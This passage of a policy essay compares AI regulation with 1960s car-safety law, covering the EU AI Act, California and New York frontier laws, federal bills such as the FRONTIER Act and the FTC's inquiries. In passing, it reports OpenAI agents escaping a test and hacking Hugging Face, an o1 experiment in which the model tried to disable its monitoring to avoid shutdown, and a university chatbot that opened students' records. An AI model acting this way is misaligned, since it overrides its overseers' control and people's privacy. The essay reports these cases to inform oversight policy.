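| EU AI Act, banned practices | No harmful manipulation, no exploiting of children's vulnerability | – | – | February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful | Evaluate and reduce risks of the most powerful | Technical documentation, summary of training data | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
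| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Event logs, stop function, "appropriate" accuracy | Risk management | Instructions and documentation | Originally August 2026 and August 2027; the Commission proposed delays to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 |

Exposure of harms explains only some of the entries in this table. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and based it on decades of product-safety law. SB 53 came out of a lobbying battle that The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* says lasted years. Experts' warnings about future disasters did more to bring it about than any injury did. Only SB 243 requires a design feature in response to harm to a named victim.

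### How the stronger versions fell away

A stricter draft came first for each of the American frontier laws and in the debate on chatbots. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He thought it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a paper from the industry association CCIA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators then shifted their attention from liability to transparency.

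A year later Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Newsom said the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

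The objections to these drafts had some merit. Critics of SB 1047 pointed out that a fixed computing threshold could catch routine work and miss smaller models that were just as capable. No developer could be sure that a current language model meets the standard of being "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, because nobody can test every conversation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues more generally that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

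The argument that design rules are premature is persuasive for the behaviour of models but weak for features of the software around them. The way to restore a deleted file does not change with each new model, and a shutdown requirement need not depend on how the model works. Legislators seem to have treated all design rules as equally premature, and so dropped the enforceable ones along with the vague ones.

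### Bills in Washington

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. Developers' duties would increase with their size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Almost all of these duties concern process and disclosure. One co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, likes that the bill would leave start-ups alone. Another, Suhas Subramanyam, called AI risk "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass.

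The sponsors took seven weeks to turn a public draft into a bill, which then stalled. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. The House then left for a six-week recess. In the Senate, talks on the bill most likely to pass in 2026 ran into disagreements over how far to go. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had concerns.

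Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Outside evaluators would examine the developers, who could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

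In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, so they could compete to be the cheapest and least troublesome. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would be instructed to weigh the harm of a ban to the developer but not the harm of inaction. Commerce could never define what counts as a safe model. Hashim does think the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that break containment.

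One fair reason to involve a judge is that an administration could use the power to block models against companies it dislikes, and Hashim himself writes that the executive branch has targeted Anthropic. But the 1966 Act offers a better answer. It also required the government to go to court to stop the sale of a car, but the government had to prove only that the car failed a published standard. Without standards, every case would depend on a prediction of catastrophe. A case against the rigid steering column, which killed drivers one at a time, would have had little chance of meeting that test.

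Anthropic defended its draft bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the bill put existing proposals into legislative language and left out some of what Anthropic wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

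Other proposals come closer to design rules. A bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require the biggest developers to maintain an off switch for their most capable models. The Department of Homeland Security could order its use in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This equipment standard would also need a test, because a switch that stops one copy of a model may leave others running. The sponsors announced the bill days after OpenAI's hack became public, which is as direct a link between exposure and a design proposal as any in AI.

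Senator Mark Kelly's framework most resembles the 1966 Act. It would give federal agencies and laboratories six months to define levels of hazard and the safeguards each requires. In 1966 Congress gave the Secretary of Commerce less than five months but told him to begin with existing standards, and the agencies and laboratories under Kelly's framework would have far fewer of those to draw on.

Three House members from both parties published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The outline, which is not yet a bill, combines required safety frameworks with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Kornbluh, testers assigned by the government would check models before release or wide internal use, and developers would be liable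 for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. Assigning testers this way would address much of Hashim's worry about evaluators competing to please their clients.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Supporters argue that no standard could make such a system safe because nobody knows how to do it. The magazine *Reason* objected that the list of traits would criminalize some existing AI. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A ban does set limits on what a product may be, but the car campaign offers little guidance on bans because hardly anyone in 1966 wanted to abolish cars.

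Bills on children and liability address harms with clearer victims. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to check users' ages and keep AI companions away from minors. Opponents say that adults would have to hand over identity documents and that some lonely teenagers would lose a source of help. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue over their design in federal court. This would settle the dispute over whether they are products or services, which is now before the judge in the ChatGPT cases, but would leave juries to decide whether a design is acceptable.

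### Overriding the states

Since 2025 the federal government has worked harder at stopping state AI laws than at writing its own. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws into a budget bill in May 2025, and the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. That December, Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

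Supporters of a federal override argue that it would prevent a patchwork of fifty state laws, as Lyndon Johnson argued to the governors in 1966. The argument was stronger for cars, because a factory could not easily build a different steering column for each state, whereas the three state frontier laws are so alike that one set of documents would satisfy most of their requirements. The signatories of ARI's letter want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and the SAFE AI outline takes that approach. Some Republican governors would agree, and Florida's Ron DeSantis and Utah's Spencer Cox are pursuing their own state rules. In 1966, by contrast, most of the governors who spoke up were glad to leave car safety rules to the federal government.

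The 1966 Act took away states' right to set different standards, but in return the public got binding federal standards within months. The FRONTIER Act would replace state laws on frameworks and reports with a federal law that covers both and adds audits. That may be a small improvement today, but it could block design rules that states have begun to consider. An expert report for Newsom proposes that developers prove their shutdown mechanism works, and that state-licensed auditors continuously monitor the largest developers. According to Hashim, neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would override child-safety laws, so the features that SB 243 requires would probably remain mandatory.

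### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act without a new law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the harm to children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. Axios reported that the FTC had since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

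Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC usually ends such cases with an order that binds one company, often for twenty years, and can require particular safeguards. A series of similar orders could work like the cigarette settlement. But the FTC looks at whether a company misled its customers or treated them unfairly, which covers a chatbot sold as safe for teenagers much better than an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers.

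### How far the sequence has gone

The government published its first car standards less than two years after Ribicoff opened his hearings in March 1965. In the more than two years since Garcia sued, the exposure of AI harms has led to hearings, some required features for companion chatbots, and several federal bills, one of which would mandate an off switch.

AI regulation in the United States is therefore roughly where car regulation was in early 1966. The harms have been exposed and bills have been introduced, but the main difference is that the president opposes the bills. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January after the midterm elections, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), although AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.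 Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

A veto is not certain. Trump has signed a law on AI-generated intimate images, and a worse incident could change his mind or frighten enough Republicans into overriding him. Even then, the bill closest to passing, the FRONTIER Act, would mostly require audits and reports. In 1966 the scandal led Congress to require safety standards that the original bill had only allowed. The FRONTIER Act would need a larger change, because its sponsors would first have to add standards for the AI systems themselves.

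## Can safety standards be written in time for AI?

About 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads by the time Congress acted in 1966. Nobody would accept that many deaths from AI before the first standard. But standards are slow to write even when a law calls for them. In his *2026 SAE Conference Keynote*, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison (2026) put the average time from first research to final rule at seven years. According to *Automated Driving Meets Regulation*, a Mobility Engineering article from about 2016, a change could take a decade of research to justify.

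By Morrison's average, a regulator that started work on a rule for language models in 2019, when the best of them could write a few plausible paragraphs, would have finished in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that year.

Safety standards can be written in less than seven years. The first ones for cars took less than five months because engineers and government purchasing officials had already written most of them.

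### Slow cars and fast models

AI models change within months. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft of their California report in March 2025, and by the final version in June they had new evidence to add on weapons risks. In February Anthropic had reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards against helping people make such weapons. By May it had released that model with those safeguards.

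A safety standard for new cars takes years to reach most of the cars on the road. The average car on American roads is 13 years old, according to Morrison. If a standard applied to new cars from September 2031, about half the cars on the road in the early 2040s would still be older than the standard. But an AI developer that runs its model on its own computers can give every user a new safeguard on the same day, or remove one just as quickly. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't change their copies.

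| | Cars | AI systems | Effect on the precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before the first standards | About 1.5 million deaths | No agreed count | Hurts, because waiting for a similar record is unacceptable |
| Life of the product | Average car is 13 years old | Months for leading models | Hurts rules about the model, much less so rules about the software around it |
| Fixing products already in use | Recall, if the owner responds | Same day if the developer runs the system | Helps |
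| Fixing copies that others hold | Recall again | Practically impossible | Hurts |

How quickly a rule goes out of date depends largely on how it is written. Morrison's favourite example is the standard for vehicle lights, which specifies their performance at 12.8 volts of direct current. A carmaker that wants 48-volt electrics has to add a converter, which costs money without improving safety. By contrast, NHTSA has proposed letting driverless cars omit the brake pedal while keeping the required stopping distance, according to Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026). Software doesn't need a pedal, but the car must still stop within a safe distance. For the same reason, a rule that an AI agent must be able to restore deleted files should last much longer than one that names a training method.

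### What a mandate added to automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking detects an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. It is a useful case for judging whether a binding rule is worth waiting for, because a voluntary promise preceded the rule.

In September 2015 ten carmakers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, that they would make automatic emergency braking standard. By March 2016 twenty carmakers, which together sold nearly all new cars in the United States, had joined the agreement and accepted a deadline of September 2022. No court can enforce such an agreement, as Mashaw and Harfst point out, but it largely worked. Some form of automatic braking is now in 90 percent of new cars, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB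 Rule* (2026), which cites NHTSA. The Insurance Institute has found that cars with the system rear-end other cars about half as often as cars without it.

The promise was also easy to keep. A car could satisfy it by slowing from 25 to 15 mph before hitting a stationary car, and it didn't have to react to pedestrians.

Congress ordered a binding standard for automatic emergency braking in November 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Standard 127. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes its requirements. A car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.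 Most carmakers had until September 2029 to comply.

The carmakers' association asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. In November 2024 the agency clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but rejected most of the other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The association's president called this "a disastrous decision" that would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers. The association sued on January 17, 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office, and the new administration had the case put on hold.

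On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 date remains in force until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety treated the delay as settled. NHTSA explained the proposal in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, citing preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

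That finding is also the best evidence of what the mandate adds. Ten years after the first promise, carmakers had put automatic braking in nearly every new car, but had not made it reliable at high speed or after dark. The standard is meant to force them to improve it. Buyers can easily check whether a car has automatic braking, but not how well it works at night, and some of the people who need it to work at night are pedestrians, who don't choose the car.

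NHTSA estimates that a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, minus any that carmakers prevent without the rule. There is still a reasonable case for the delay. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason can cause a crash, and early air bags killed children, which shows that a compulsory device can be dangerous. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking, but it has also asked for comments on core elements of the rule, so the standard could end up weaker as well as later.

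Milder measures have also been delayed or weakened. NHTSA postponed for a year an update to its star ratings that included automatic braking for pedestrians, after carmakers complained that the agency had not published a related test procedure (Insurance Journal, 2025). The agency also relaxed a new rule on seat belt warnings at the industry's request, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

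AI companies have also made promises. Several signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, and many have published safety frameworks. These documents share no common test, not even one as modest as losing 10 mph, so it is hard to tell when a company has broken a promise.

### What the California report takes from seat belts

Bommasani and colleagues use seat belts to argue that safety and innovation need not conflict. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, and the United States required belts from 1968, after years of debate and industry opposition. NHTSA estimates that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year for four decades. Belts don't stop a car from taking people where they want to go, and they haven't made cars unaffordable or American carmakers less competitive than foreign ones.

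Carmakers had made lap belts standard before the federal government required them. The report cites a 1984 poll in which 65 percent of Americans opposed compulsory belt laws, but by then every new car had belts and the argument was over whether to make people wear them. Americans accepted the equipment fairly easily and rebelled only against the ignition interlock of 1974.

So the claim that a safety rule only slightly reduces usefulness holds for seat belts but not for the interlock, though both were meant to protect the same person in the same crash. Expense is a smaller problem. The safety equipment in an average 2019 car cost about a twentieth of $50,000, Morrison's figure for the average price of a new car in 2025. He is right, though, that high car prices keep older, less safe cars on the road longer.

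AI safeguards differ in the same way. A backup that lets users restore deleted files uses some storage, but most people would never notice it. Having to approve every payment is more annoying. A filter that blocks dangerous requests can take away part of what people use the product for. In a hypothetical case, one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about a hundred harmless requests for each dangerous one. This may still be worthwhile if the danger is a biological weapon, but users lose more than they do by wearing a seat belt.

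The report itself lists ways in which the comparison fails:

- AI changes many times faster than cars did, so society has only a fraction of the time to decide on rules.
- A country can regulate the cars on its own roads, while computing technologies cross borders.
- A seat belt greatly reduces the wearer's own risk, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society once the systems are in wide use.

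The point about borders is serious. A government can set conditions for any company that sells to its residents, but it can't do much about an attacker abroad who has downloaded a model. The point about opting out seems to favour mandates, because people who can't protect themselves from a product, such as pedestrians around cars, depend more on its design.

Bommasani and colleagues take no position on particular laws, and most of their principles concern transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They do not recommend anything like a belt requirement, although their own example would support going that far, at least for safeguards as cheap as a belt.

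### Harms too large to learn from

A critic could accept all this and still say that the car campaign is the wrong model for the worst AI risks. The argument goes like this:

1. The rules for cars came from studying people who had already been killed or injured.
2. Some AI harms could be so large that no society could accept even one as the price of learning.
3. Rules against those harms must therefore come before the harms are exposed, whereas with cars exposure came first.

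The first premise is mostly true, although some of the best evidence came from survivors, such as the men whose falls DeHaven studied and Stapp, who rode a rocket sled. Deaths have not always been enough to produce rules. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former adviser to NHTSA describes pleading with a Senate committee in 2016 to regulate AI in vehicles. Weeks later, Joshua Brown died while using his Tesla's Autopilot feature. The adviser counts at least 25 deaths linked to automotive AI since then and says the government still had not acted.

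The second premise is harder to judge. Bommasani and colleagues, summarising an international panel's report, wrote in 2025 that some experts thought society-wide harm was decades away while others thought it could come within months. The panel listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing. The Hugging Face hack has since shown that agents can break into a real company without being told to, but not how much damage they could do.

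The disagreement matters because a rule's value depends on the likelihood of the disaster it is meant to prevent. If a disaster that would kill a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a rule that halves that chance saves 500 lives a year on average, more than NHTSA expects from Standard 127. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the rule saves five. Nobody can measure which figure is closer, but that doesn't mean the risk is small. Bommasani and colleagues point to climate change, where economists justified early action with projections, but climate models rest on well-understood physics, and forecasts of AI disasters have no comparable basis.

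The third premise wrongly assumes that exposure requires a catastrophe. In 1962 Congress tightened the law on new drugs after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The United States had largely escaped the disaster because an official, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the American market.

Tests can expose a danger even earlier. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o1 model, led to believe that it would be shut down if it pursued its goal, tried to disable its monitoring 5 percent of the time. Nobody was hurt, and the result was public before anyone had to rely on the model to behave well in such a situation. Such tests provide some evidence of danger, although a model may recognise that it is being tested.

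However, warnings only help if people act on them. Researchers had been warning about weak security since at least the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant only to count the computers on the internet, but it spread to between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses he had exploited stayed in the network's design, and later commercial users inherited them.

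Many AI near misses leave even less of a record. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university chatbot meant to answer questions about the academic calendar. It had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but kept no record of the incident because no rule required one.

Regulators can also act too early. NHTSA has said that industry pioneered nearly every major vehicle safety invention, from seat belts to stability control, and that the agency adopted them afterwards. If no remedy exists yet, a regulator may require something useless. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that campaigners in 2017 were wrong to think that slowing driverless cars would make people safer, because these cars are now far safer than human drivers. That is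 a good argument about driverless cars, since human-driven cars kill nearly 40,000 Americans a year. It applies less well to an AI agent that manages someone's files, because delaying it is inconvenient and may lose people money, but seldom leads to deaths.

The objection is therefore right about harms that might arrive without warning and have no known remedy. Loss of control over a highly capable model could be one. A standard like the one for steering columns can't help there, because there is no working safeguard to require.

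### Approval before sale

Drug law offers an alternative. An American drug company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, whereas a carmaker certifies its own cars. *The Future of NHTSA*, from the carmakers' group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, summarises a discussion among nine former heads of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. One of them asked whether self-certification suits emerging technologies.

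If a product needs approval before sale, the manufacturer has to show that it is safe, and the government doesn't have to show that it is dangerous. Uncertainty then delays the sale rather than the rule. This is attractive if the first failure could be a disaster.

A regulator needs evidence before it can approve a design. Drug companies can run trials on a few thousand patients and compare those who took the drug with those who did not. No trial yet predicts as well how a general-purpose AI model will behave with hundreds of millions of users, and the developer may change the model again the following month. An overloaded regulator may also rely on the maker's own engineers. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve aircraft designs, but it let Boeing do part of the safety certification for the 737 MAX before the plane's fatal crashes.

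Approval before sale would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face hack, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. To prevent a similar hack, a regulator would have to approve the test environment or the most dangerous experiments. August proposes a lighter form of oversight, in which developers register their most advanced models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and let independent auditors into their testing environments. This would give outsiders earlier warning, though registration alone wouldn't stop an unsafe release.

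### Revising the standard after each incident

For self-driving cars, Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, proposes standards that improve after every crash:

1. The regulator requires each car to record enough data to reconstruct a crash.
2. After a crash, the regulator replays it in a simulator and changes one thing at a time. Would the car have missed the pedestrian if it had braked a second earlier, or detected her three seconds sooner?
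3. If a change would have prevented the crash at reasonable cost, the regulator adds it to the standard.
4. Manufacturers send the correction to every car as a software update.

Companies already do much of this. When an Apple test car nearly hit a jogger, engineers found that the car had first classified him as a stationary object, and they updated the software. NHTSA's order to report automated-driving crashes is a crude version of the first step. Ann Carlson, the agency's former head, said the order lets it act immediately on a problem (Transport Topics' *NHTSA Capable of Regulating High-Tech Vehicles, Carlson Says*). But Fodouop complains that the agency asked for written descriptions on PDF forms, when a self-driving car can record a terabyte of data in less than an hour.

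The method would suit AI agents well because their logs record each command. A regulator could replay an incident with tighter permissions or a working backup and see whether the damage still occurs. The method would suit chatbots less well, because a regulator who changed one reply would have to guess what the user would have said next, and no simulator can predict that reliably for a suicidal teenager.

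The other difficulty is that the law makes rulemaking slow. A company can correct its software in days, but NHTSA has to propose each new standard, collect comments and defend the result in court. Unless Congress created a faster procedure, the regulator would still be responding to the first accident years later. One compromise would be to keep the requirement in the standard constant and let the regulator add test cases quickly. For example, the standard would always require an agent to restore deleted files, while the list of mistakes the test covers would grow after each incident. Developers would need some notice of the new cases, or they could fairly complain that the government had changed the test after they had certified the product.

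Fodouop's approach works only if society can tolerate the failures people learn from. It can tolerate a deleted folder and even a single car crash. For the few systems whose first serious failure might kill thousands, some form of approval makes more sense, even with imperfect tests. Someone would have to identify these systems before any of them has failed.
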